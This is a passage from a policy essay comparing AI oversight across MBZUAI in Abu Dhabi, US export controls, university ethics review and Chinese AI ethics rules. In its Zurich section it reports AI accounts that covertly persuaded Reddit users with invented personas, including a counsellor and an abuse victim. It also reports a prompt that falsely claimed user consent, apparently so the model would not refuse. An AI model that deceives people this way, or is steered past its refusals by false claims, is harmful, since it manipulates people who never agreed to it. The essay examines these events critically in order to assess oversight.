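Rus is the only trustee without a post in Abu Dhabi's government, its AI companies, the university's management or a chip company. She may well be independent of the effort to build K2 Think, but one trustee in nine cannot block a decision, and the people who want the model built decide whether to renew her term. Su is independent of Abu Dhabi, but her company sells the kind of chip AI developers need. The previous board had more outsiders, including professors from Oxford and Michigan State, although the Oxford professor had been MBZUAI's interim president and a government minister chaired the board.

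The AI council also lacks independence. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* describes the council as regulating AI and also leading funding, investment and research programmes. According to the UAE Embassy, the council announced the creation of MGX. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the council, MGX and G42. Peng Xiao, who heads G42, kept his seat on the council when the ruler renewed it in October 2025, so he would help write any safety rule the council made for K2 Think, which G42 helped launch.

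None of this shows that anyone has suppressed a safety concern. Concentrated control even has an advantage, because whoever holds it could halt a model without first persuading a parliament or a court. But the value of that power depends on the holder's reasons for using it. When K2 Think came out, Sheikh Tahnoon praised it on social media as a significant step for the UAE.

The founding law names no ethics or safety body. It does let the trustees set up committees that include outsiders, so they could create a release committee without new legislation. The law also requires outside auditors, but only for the accounts, and the trustees choose them.

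People outside the government have one possible way to complain about a model. A resolution in the same issue of the *Gazette* allowed the Abu Dhabi Executive Office to receive complaints from people and companies and to order government entities to correct violations. This would apply if the university counts as a government entity, but the office would normally pass the complaint back to the university.

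### The safety tests on V2

The developers ran the last evaluation of V2 before release themselves. They used libra-eval, a framework that runs a range of safety benchmarks, and added red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) on matters specific to regions and cultures. MBZUAI grouped the results into four areas.

| Area | Safety rate | MBZUAI's risk label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
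| Content and public safety | 98.20% | Low | Answers about violence, hate, crime and medicine |
| Truthfulness and reliability | 97.98% | Low | False or deceptive statements |
| Societal alignment | 97.25% | Low | Discriminatory, biased or toxic output |
| Data and infrastructure | 83.00% | Critical | Privacy, leaks of personal information and physical safety |

MBZUAI released the model despite labelling it "Critical" in one of four areas. It described the overall results as exceptional and said there was "room for improvement" in physical safety and leaks of personal information. It did not define "Critical", which may be only a band on a scoring scale. Even so, it is odd that MBZUAI did not explain why releasing a model with that label was acceptable.

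The account includes no pass mark. Xing or the trustees had the authority to delay the release, but they were not required to do so after a bad score, and the tests came so late that a delay would have been awkward. The Swiss team also judged its own model, Apertus, but it did report that it had found nothing serious enough to delay the release.

Most of the tests also measured how often V2 refuses harmful requests, which is the wrong thing to measure for an open-weight model. V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and MBZUAI calls this an improvement of over 66% on earlier releases. The refusal rate is useful to a company that offers V2 as a chatbot, but much less useful for judging what someone could do after downloading the weights and training the refusals away. That depends mainly on how good V2's exploits are once it agrees to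 write them, and the published summary does not report a test of this.

Under IFM's terms of use, the user is "solely responsible" if something goes wrong, and the institutions involved accept no liability. Like the indemnity clause for Apertus, these terms do not bind anyone the user harms.

K2 Horizon is much more capable, and MBZUAI's launch announcement does not mention safety testing at all. EU law applies to the university as it does to ETH Zurich, since people in the EU can download the models. But K2 Horizon probably falls below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, reports that four of the six models share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If the largest model is one of them, its initial training took about

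6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

because it uses 23 billion parameters per token. The true total is higher, as IFM also trained the model further and generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data. It would have to more than triple to reach the EU's 10²⁵.

### American control over chips

The United States controls sales of advanced AI chips to the Emirates, independently of Abu Dhabi. These sales need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, unless the buyer is on an approved list. BIS drew up that list in July 2026, in a rule that loosened the controls considerably.

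The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) now allows UAE government agencies, certain US AI companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies to buy chips without a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, a member of the G42 group. Every end user of the chips must also be on the list of permitted buyers. Other companies can apply, and BIS decides case by case.

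G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply to keep their status. This could matter for oversight because American courts and regulators could reach G42 more easily if it were a US company, though the university that builds the models would still belong to Abu Dhabi.

The stated conditions concern security and trade. BIS considers US national security and foreign policy interests, and the applicant's record of complying with export rules. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises that exporters must still screen customers and end uses, check sanctions lists and keep records. End-use rules come closest to addressing model safety, since they restrict sales for purposes such as weapons programmes. But they depend on what the buyer intends to do with the chips, so a university that trained a dangerous model by accident and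 published it would not break a rule against diverting chips.

The US government could have asked for more in return for the chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership and the UAE's efforts to prevent diversion as reasons for the decision. It adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. If the US could obtain investment in return for chips, it could presumably also have obtained outside safety tests for models trained on them. The Commerce Department also knew that export controls can apply directly to models, because it had used them a month earlier to make a US developer withdraw two of its own.

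It is unclear how far chip export controls can be used to oversee MBZUAI. The rule approves government agencies but excludes government-owned corporations and agencies' contractors and grantees. A university with its own legal personality and a government budget could belong to either group. IFM also has a laboratory in Silicon Valley, and chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. A safety condition on chip exports would therefore work best if it covered the model's builder wherever the training took place.

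### The state laboratory next door

Abu Dhabi also has a state laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon series of AI models. The institute belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council. According to the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2020), a separate law founded that council, and the chairman of the Executive Council chose the research council's board and secretary-general. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs MBZUAI's trustees, sits on the research council's board.

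MBZUAI, a university, and the institute, a laboratory, are useful to compare because they have the same government and funder. An order to either would come by almost the same route, from the same small group of people. The institute released its first large Falcon models in 2023 with open weights and part of the training data, whereas MBZUAI now aims to publish everything. This difference in openness appears to reflect choices by each institution's leaders, which they could reverse, rather than whether it is a university or a laboratory.

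### Whether openness can replace oversight

MBZUAI presents openness as a form of accountability. Xing said the transparency of the first K2 Think would bring "reproducible and accountable AI". He told Reuters that K2 Horizon should also show policymakers and regulators that openness and good performance are compatible (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

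When a model's data and code are public, outside researchers can study it without the trustees' permission, and no official can stop them. For example, test questions left in the training data would inflate V2's scores. Its developers said they had removed them, and anyone can search the data to check. Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can also help researchers identify when a model acquired a worrying ability. Regulators often see less than this of closed models, even when they have legal powers over them.

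However, the evidence can come after the model. MBZUAI announced on 3 September that K2 Horizon came with its training data. A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the promised data were still missing. Xing's paper of 16 November lists the data among the released material. People could therefore run the models before they could examine the training data, which is the wrong order for safety.

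Few outsiders can check everything, because reproducing such a model takes substantial computing resources, as tbreak points out. The Apertus team used about 6 million GPU hours for 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, repeating the initial training of K2 Horizon's largest model would take about 2.7 million GPU hours. Most researchers will have to settle for studying the data and the finished model.

Outside testers who find something dangerous in the model can publish it, and MBZUAI may listen. Xing told *The National* that "criticisms and stress tests" help to improve the model, and V2 handled exploit requests better than its predecessor. But nobody can make the university respond, and people who downloaded the old version can keep using it after a better one is released.

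How serious this is depends partly on the size of the model. K2 Horizon's smallest models can run on a watch or a phone, so people can use them without going through a company. The largest and most capable model needs powerful servers, and many people will use it through companies such as Amazon Web Services and Cerebras. Those companies could switch it off, and a government could order them to. That would cut off casual users, but not a well-funded group with its own copy and servers, which is the kind of user that most worries the people who write safety rules.

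MBZUAI's openness would be more useful if the university published the data, test results and a pass mark a few weeks before the weights. Outsiders could then object while the university could still withhold the model. The trustees already have the power to adopt such a rule.

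## The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment: what ethics review can stop

Ethics committees are one reason to expect that outsiders can hold universities to account more easily than companies. An AI experiment that began at the University of Zurich, a public university, shows how little a committee may be able to do. The university's committee examined the plan seven months before the experiment started and objected to the same things that later caused an outcry, but the researchers went ahead.

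### The experiment

ChangeMyView is a forum on the social media site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta". The forum bans AI-written comments unless the author discloses them.

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons. Nobody told the forum's users, its moderators or Reddit. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The researchers found the AI three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

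The accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. The moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among their personas. A second language model read people's earlier posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to personalise the comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the second model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably to keep the model from refusing.

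The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it was harmless. If so, one of them approved a comment to a stranger that gave a made-up first-person account of child sexual abuse.

### What the committee advised

The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that it was the only one to use AI bots.

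The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Following the last recommendation would have ruled out the experiment as designed, because the forum bans undisclosed AI and the moderators say they would have declined a request to allow it. The committee had identified the central problem but left the researchers to resolve it.

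A refusal might not have stopped the researchers either. The university told reporters that the ethics committee's assessments are "not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The committee's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), allow it to give a positive, negative or conditional opinion but set no penalty for ignoring a negative one. The university did not tell the press which opinion the Reddit study received, but the researchers told the moderators that the committee had approved it and quoted an approval number.

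The committee does have some indirect power. Funders and publishers often require ethics approval, as the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) notes, so a researcher without it may lose a grant or a journal article. But a journal learns very little from an approval number if the committee attached advice that the researchers then ignored.

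A university can give its ethics committee more weight without a new law. At HfH, a Zurich college that trains special-needs teachers, researchers must consult the committee about any project that raises ethical questions. If they depart from its recommendation, they must give written reasons and get approval from the body that authorises the project. A rule like this would have required someone at the University of Zurich to decide whether the experiment could break the forum's rules.

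#### Changes after the review

According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments that appealed to people's values. The researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without consulting the committee again.

The committee's rules on changes to a study are weak. Researchers fill in a checklist of ethical risks before they apply, and they "should" apply again if a change means that they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question they had answered "no" to before. If they had already answered "yes", the study can become much more intrusive on that point without triggering a new review. For example, a checklist from the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee (2022), apparently Zurich's, treats information about political views as sensitive. Researchers studying political polarisation may well have ticked that box from the start, in which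 case guessing users' politics from their old posts would not have changed the answer.

The researchers also cited a provision for group applications, which lets a committee assess several related studies before all the details are settled. This saves time when the studies are similar. In this case, the application grouped a covert experiment on the public with three studies that used no AI bots, and the moderators reasonably saw a high risk of abuse.

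The university says that responsibility for the experiment lies with the researchers. By its account, the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, and none of the university's researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the university also said that it had formally warned the principal investigator, which is hard to reconcile with that account unless the principal investigator was someone other than the lead researcher or the university warned a former employee. The ethics committee's positive opinions last up to four years, and its rules don't cover applicants who leave. The researchers could therefore still cite the committee's approval even though, by the university's account, the committee no longer had any authority over them.

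### What happened when the experiment became public

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, apologise and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The committee's chair replied that it had investigated carefully and would be stricter, but had no legal authority to block a paper. The university also argued that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, so suppressing it would be disproportionate.

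The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts, some of which it had already removed during the experiment for breaking its terms, without knowing what they were for. The moderators' complaint had not stopped publication, but by 29 April bad publicity and the threat of legal action had led the researchers to decide against it. They later apologised.

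Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case. She was concerned about the profiling of users, but first had to establish whether the university or private individuals had carried out the research. The answer would determine which authority could act, because a Swiss canton's commissioner supervises public bodies, while federal law covers private individuals.

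The university promised a stricter review process and said that its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. Five months later, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guidance for applicants, did not mention moderators or platform rules. It does require researchers to explain any deception to participants immediately after collecting the data, and to get written consent to use data from anyone they observed covertly. But researchers still decide whether a change to a group of studies needs a new application. The university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) likewise lets the person responsible for a study decide whether to apply at all. The committee may be stricter in its meetings than on paper, but only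 with the studies submitted to it.

### Could a better committee have stopped it?

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that before letting researchers skip consent, she would have checked that the risk was no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth the intrusion. She said researchers should also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils.

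The experiment fails at least two of these tests. Hurst thought that the AI's pose as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, and the users learned of the study from the moderators. The researchers' best defence is that no other method would have worked, since people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently. OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, which the moderators considered far more ethical. That kind of test cannot show how unsuspecting users respond in a live conversation, so the Zurich researchers did have a real gap to fill. But the moderators should have had a part in deciding whether filling it was worth the deception. They regularly help researchers who ask first, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*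 (2025).

Hurst also admitted that she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a therapist or an abuse victim. This is a serious problem for any committee that reviews AI research, because it can't read a language model's comments before the study as it could read a questionnaire. The committee would have to approve limits on what the model may say, such as a ban on invented trauma, and have someone check that the researchers kept to them.

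The Zurich committee's membership would not necessarily help with this. The faculty assembly elects at least seven members from different fields for four-year terms. Most are professors in the faculty, and at least one must come from another faculty or institution. Staff and student groups also have representatives, but the rules reserve no seat for a member of the public. The committee can call in experts when it lacks knowledge of a subject.

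### Which research counts

The Reddit study needed no approval under Swiss law because persuading healthy people on a forum is not research on diseases or the human body. Other parts of the University of Zurich have similarly loose rules, and the medical faculty does not require researchers to submit studies to its own committee.

The United States has a broader rule for the research it funds, the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects. It is known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies adopted the same text. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A study involves human subjects if researchers obtain information about living people by intervening or interacting with them, or use their identifiable private information. Researchers who have a bot argue with Reddit users to measure its persuasiveness are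 clearly interacting with human subjects.

Training a model on the same user's public posts usually does not count, just as building Apertus fell outside the usual remit of Swiss committees. The researchers have no contact with the user, and under the Common Rule a post that anyone can read is generally not private information. Researchers who use existing posts rarely mention ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that examined papers using Reddit data and found a term such as "institutional review board" in only 13.9% of them. Some of the others may have had a review without reporting it.

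An institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics committee, has at least five members. One must have mainly non-scientific interests, and one must have no other connection with the institution. Under the Common Rule, an IRB has powers that the Zurich committee lacked. It can refuse a study, and the university's management cannot overrule the refusal. Researchers need its agreement before they change an approved plan, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. The IRB can also suspend a study that departs from what it approved.

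Even an IRB with these powers is a poor check on a frontier model. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from a study among the study's risks. An IRB can protect the volunteers who test a chatbot, but it is not supposed to refuse the study because criminals might later misuse the model.

### Why the rule misses most companies

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, and many universities' policies extend it to the rest of their research. It does not bind a company that pays for its own experiments. *Artificial Intelligence, Social Responsibility, and the Roles of the University* (Bosch, Chan and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies seldom have IRBs.

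The rule could instead have depended on the kind of research being done. The US Food and Drug Administration requires IRB review for clinical trials of drugs and many medical devices, regardless of who funds the trials. Maryland has extended the Common Rule's protections to all human-subjects research in the state. China's ethics rules also cover companies.

Facebook provided the best-known example of the gap. For a week in January 2012, it changed what about 689,000 users saw in their news feeds. Users who saw fewer positive posts from their friends then used slightly fewer positive words and more negative words in their own posts, while those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny, but the study implied that a company could shift the mood of many people without their knowledge. It appeared in a scientific journal in 2014, with one author from Facebook and two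 who had worked on it at Cornell University.

Cornell's IRB did not review Facebook's experiment. Cornell concluded that its researchers were not directly engaged in human-subjects research, on the grounds that Facebook had run the study for its own purposes and the researchers had seen only the results, not data about individual users. The journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. According to Swissinfo, Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

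Cornell's reading of the rule was defensible, but it left an obvious loophole. Academics can help design an experiment and write it up without review if a company handles the part involving human subjects. In Zurich, the lead researcher's departure had a similar effect. Both universities had a review committee, and the dispute in each case was about whether the experiment belonged to the university.

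Some companies have set up their own ethics reviews. Bosch and colleagues name the Ethics Review Program at Microsoft Research as a notable exception to the general pattern, and Facebook introduced an internal review process for research after the 2014 controversy. A company can give its board the power to stop a product test, which would be more authority than the Zurich committee had. But the company can also ignore or abolish the board, and outsiders usually have no right to see its decisions. A company board is therefore an oversight lever only if a law or contract backs it.

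### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University has tried to cover the risks that the Common Rule leaves out. Its Ethics and Society Review considers what a project could do to society, including groups that take no part in the study. It began in 2020 with grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the possible harms and what they will do about them. The grant programme judges scientific merit as usual, then sends the proposals it wants to fund to a panel of academics from different disciplines, who read the statements. The panel can accept a statement or send comments and ask for a better answer, sometimes over several rounds. The researchers receive no money until they have completed the process.

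The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked for further work on all six large proposals and ten of the smaller ones. Common concerns were harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use, meaning that research can be used for harm as well as good.

Michael Bernstein and the other Stanford academics who designed the review also evaluated it. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers who depend on the university's grants also have some reason to speak well of its procedures. Even so, influencing about half of the projects would be a good result for a process that requires only a short statement and some correspondence.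 Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes.

The review has two advantages over the Zurich committee. Researchers cannot skip it if they want the grant, and the panel sees the project while it is still easy to change. Its power comes from control of the grant money, as with the safety conditions that American funders attach to some biology grants. But a team with other funding could carry on without it, and a promise made before a project starts achieves little if nobody checks it before the team releases a model. For a university that trains large models, the obvious improvement would be a second review at release, with both computing time and grant money depending on the result.

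### A therapist at a university and at a company

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that a university building a therapist-like AI would have to put it through ethics review, while a company would not.

This is largely true of American practice. A university team that recruited people to talk to such a system would normally need an IRB's approval. A company could launch it as a wellness app and learn from millions of conversations without calling it research. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate the app if the company claimed it treated an illness, but many app makers avoid such claims.

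The Zurich experiment shows that the comparison overstates the protection university review provides. An AI with a university committee's approval number did pose as a trauma counsellor to people who had not asked for one. The committee had advised against breaking the rules that would have kept the AI out, but its advice was not binding.

Swiss law also draws the line differently from Chesterman. Its Human Research Act applies to "any conduct of research" on human diseases that involves living people, so a company studying whether its chatbot relieved depression would need a cantonal committee's approval, just as a university would. A study of only the chatbot's effect on healthy people's sense of well-being would normally fall outside the Act, whether a company or a university ran it. The university team might still go to its faculty's committee because a funder or journal asked for approval,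 but a company that needed neither would not have that reason.

The two builders in Chesterman's example are therefore separated mostly by the difference between a study and a product. Universities mainly do studies, so they go before ethics committees more often. When a university releases a finished model to the public, as ETH Zurich and EPFL did with Apertus, its ethics committee may have no more say over the release than a company's would.

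## China: one set of rules for universities, state laboratories and firms

In Switzerland and the United States, ethics committees see more of universities' work than of companies', mainly because they review studies of people. Chinese rules name universities, research institutes and companies together, and they cover the development of AI systems as well as research on human participants. China also has almost every kind of developer, with state laboratories, a university spin-out, startups and conglomerates all training general-purpose models. Since they all work under the same law, if the kind of developer matters in itself, the difference should show in what officials can do to these organisations or in how they behave.

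### Who owns the builders

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Neither has shareholders, so officials influence them mainly through budgets and appointments.

It is harder to see who owns the companies because state money often reaches them through investment funds. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, traced the shareholders of the leading AI startups in August 2026.

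| Builder | Kind | Largest holding | State and university holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | University spin-out | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | Government bodies 4.9%, Tsinghua University 3.5% |
| DeepSeek | Startup | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | A national AI fund, 0.28% |
| Moonshot AI | Startup | Its founder, Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | Eighteen government bodies, 18.1% |

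On these figures, Moonshot, a startup, has about twice as much state ownership as Zhipu, which came out of a public university. The comparison is rough, because Zhipu's figures come from its listing prospectus while WireScreen calculated Moonshot's. None of the eighteen bodies is on Moonshot's own share register; WireScreen found them by tracing funds and partnerships back to their investors. The largest holder among them is the national pension fund, with 7.4%. Such indirect stakes don't bring much control, since a fund's managers normally cast its votes.

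DeepSeek shows that investors can fund a company without gaining control of it. Liang paid for the company out of his hedge fund. When it raised outside money in June 2026, commercial investors reportedly accepted non-voting shares and agreed not to sell them for five years. The national AI fund is the only outside investor with votes, but its 0.28% is too small to block anything Liang wants.

Zhipu has depended much more on outside investors. State-backed investors from Shanghai put in 1 billion yuan ($140 million) in July 2025, according to Caixin (2025), and China Daily (2026) counts Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds among its backers. Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 raised over HK$4.3 billion ($552 million). Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports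 that by June the company was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. A state fund that invests a billion yuan can ask for safety tests in return, but such conditions become harder to impose once a company has listed, because small shareholders who buy on an exchange can't negotiate terms.

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, needs outside investors least because it can pay for AI from its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing infrastructure over three years. It also invests in its rivals, including Moonshot and Zhipu.

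### Who needs an ethics committee, and what it examines

Ten government departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI. The measures are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the official text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *清风物语* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced them on 3 April.

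Some of the ten departments also run institutions that must follow the measures. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists among the ten the Ministry of Education, which oversees Tsinghua, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes build AI models. The state is therefore partly supervising itself, as in Abu Dhabi, though in China no single official controls both the regulators and the institutions they supervise.

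Under Article 9, universities, research institutions, medical institutions and companies that work on AI must set up an ethics committee only if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. This limit comes from the general research ethics rules that the article refers to, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). Those rules also allow an organisation without a suitable committee to send its projects to a review centre set up by a local authority or ministry.

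A project needs review if it may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. This could include training a language model on public web pages, which the Swiss and American committees would not normally review. The project leader must describe the algorithms, the sources of data and funding, the testing methods and the expected uses, according to the full translation in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The application must also include a risk assessment and an emergency plan.

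Article 15 gives the committee six things to examine:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system guard against bias and exploitation.
- **Controllability:** whether the system copes with extreme conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
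- **Transparency:** whether the builder reasonably discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks.
- **Accountability:** whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage.
- **Privacy:** whether the builder protects personal data.

Controllability comes closest to the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks cover. But the article does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, and it sets no capability level at which a committee should refuse approval. The risk assessment in an application concerns the technology's "expected application", so a committee could approve a useful coding model without considering how a criminal might use it. A committee is still free to consider this, whereas American boards are told not to count such long-range effects.

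The committee has formal power to approve a project, send it back for changes and another review, or refuse it, normally within 30 days. It must check approved projects again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. The University of Zurich's committee had none of these powers over the Reddit experiment. Under the 2023 rules, a committee has at least seven members, some from outside the organisation, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present.

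Even so, the builder sets up the committee, pays for it and provides its offices. The measures require steps to keep it independent, but a committee at DeepSeek would still have to go against the company's controlling owner to stop a project the owner wanted. Under the measures, builders must report to officials but don't have to publish any decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a committee has ever refused a model.

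### The second review

Three kinds of project also need a review by outside experts. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry's own explanation of the measures, lists them as the development of:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

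The builder's own committee reviews the project first. The builder then applies for the expert review, and where it applies depends on the kind of builder. Companies owned by the central government, and universities and research institutions directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry. All others apply to a provincial authority. Tsinghua would apply to a ministry, while Zhipu, its spin-out in the same city, would apply to the Beijing authorities.

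The provincial route may create a conflict of interest, because a city that wants its local AI developers to succeed may not choose the strictest experts. Shanghai, for example, backs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the city's state investors have put money into the startups Zhipu and StepFun.

At least five experts check whether the builder's committee followed the rules and whether its opinion was reasonable. The 2023 rules require them to consider the needs of technological development and the state of China's science and technology, which encourages them to weigh national progress against risk. Two-thirds of them must approve. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion, and must check the project at least every six months or so.

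Most leading companies can probably skip the expert review for their main products. The second category might cover every large language model, since a public chatbot can plausibly influence public opinion, but Article 26 lets builders skip the review if the project already needs a filing or licence that makes ethical compliance a condition. Generative AI services for the public need such a filing, and its rules require respect for ethics. MIIT says the exemption reduces the burden on companies.

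The algorithm filing and the ethics review are otherwise less connected than some accounts suggest. The articles Geopolitechs translates do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although its introduction says they now must.

### Sanctions and the pilot

Article 32 of the measures leaves penalties to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules list the violations, including working without approval, going beyond what a committee approved, and getting approval by fraud. An organisation investigates its own staff first, and a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion.

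The sanctions are stronger when public money is involved. The body that manages the funding investigates violations in government-funded projects. The Law on Progress of Science and Technology lets the authorities end such a project, reclaim the money and, in serious cases, bar the offender from publicly funded research for a time. A ban could threaten the survival of a state laboratory that depends on public projects. DeepSeek could ignore a ban on research grants, though officials could still order it to correct a violation, confiscate illegal income or penalise it under the other laws. Moonshot's state money came as investment rather than research grants, so officials probably couldn't reclaim it this way.

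It is too early to say how strictly anyone will apply the measures. On 9 May MIIT announced a pilot in the provinces that host national zones for AI innovation (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November in one or two cities per province. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that provincial authorities had to arrange at least three expert reviews during the six months and that the ministry checked progress monthly. The cities also had to help write standards and set up review centres.

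Three reviews in half a year is a very low minimum for provinces with many AI companies, which suggests that the system was still being built. The ministry promised the best performers publicity, funding and favourable policies. A city could earn these by setting up committees and writing standards, even if it stopped no projects.

### Filing a public chatbot

China's strongest power over a model before its launch comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers text, images, sound or video from generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

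The provider tests the service and sends the results, test questions, blocked keywords and information about its training data to the provincial branch of the regulator. Officials there also try the service, then pass the application to the national office, which publishes the names of the services that succeed. A company that adds someone else's filed model to its own app goes through a simpler registration. Although the procedure is called a filing, companies treat it as permission to launch.

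A technical document of February 2024 from China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in unusual detail.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses all political questions. It must include questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

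The document names 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and the rest are types of discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy or unreliability in specialised services. None is about helping someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. A national standard has since replaced the document and added detail, including on personal data and copyright. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers.

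Every kind of builder has gone through the procedure. The first group the regulator cleared, in August 2023, included Zhipu, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the startup MiniMax, the internet company Baidu and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. A state laboratory that wants to run a public chatbot has to file just as a startup does. This is the clearest evidence in China that an oversight measure can work the same way on very different builders.

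### Research and weights-only releases

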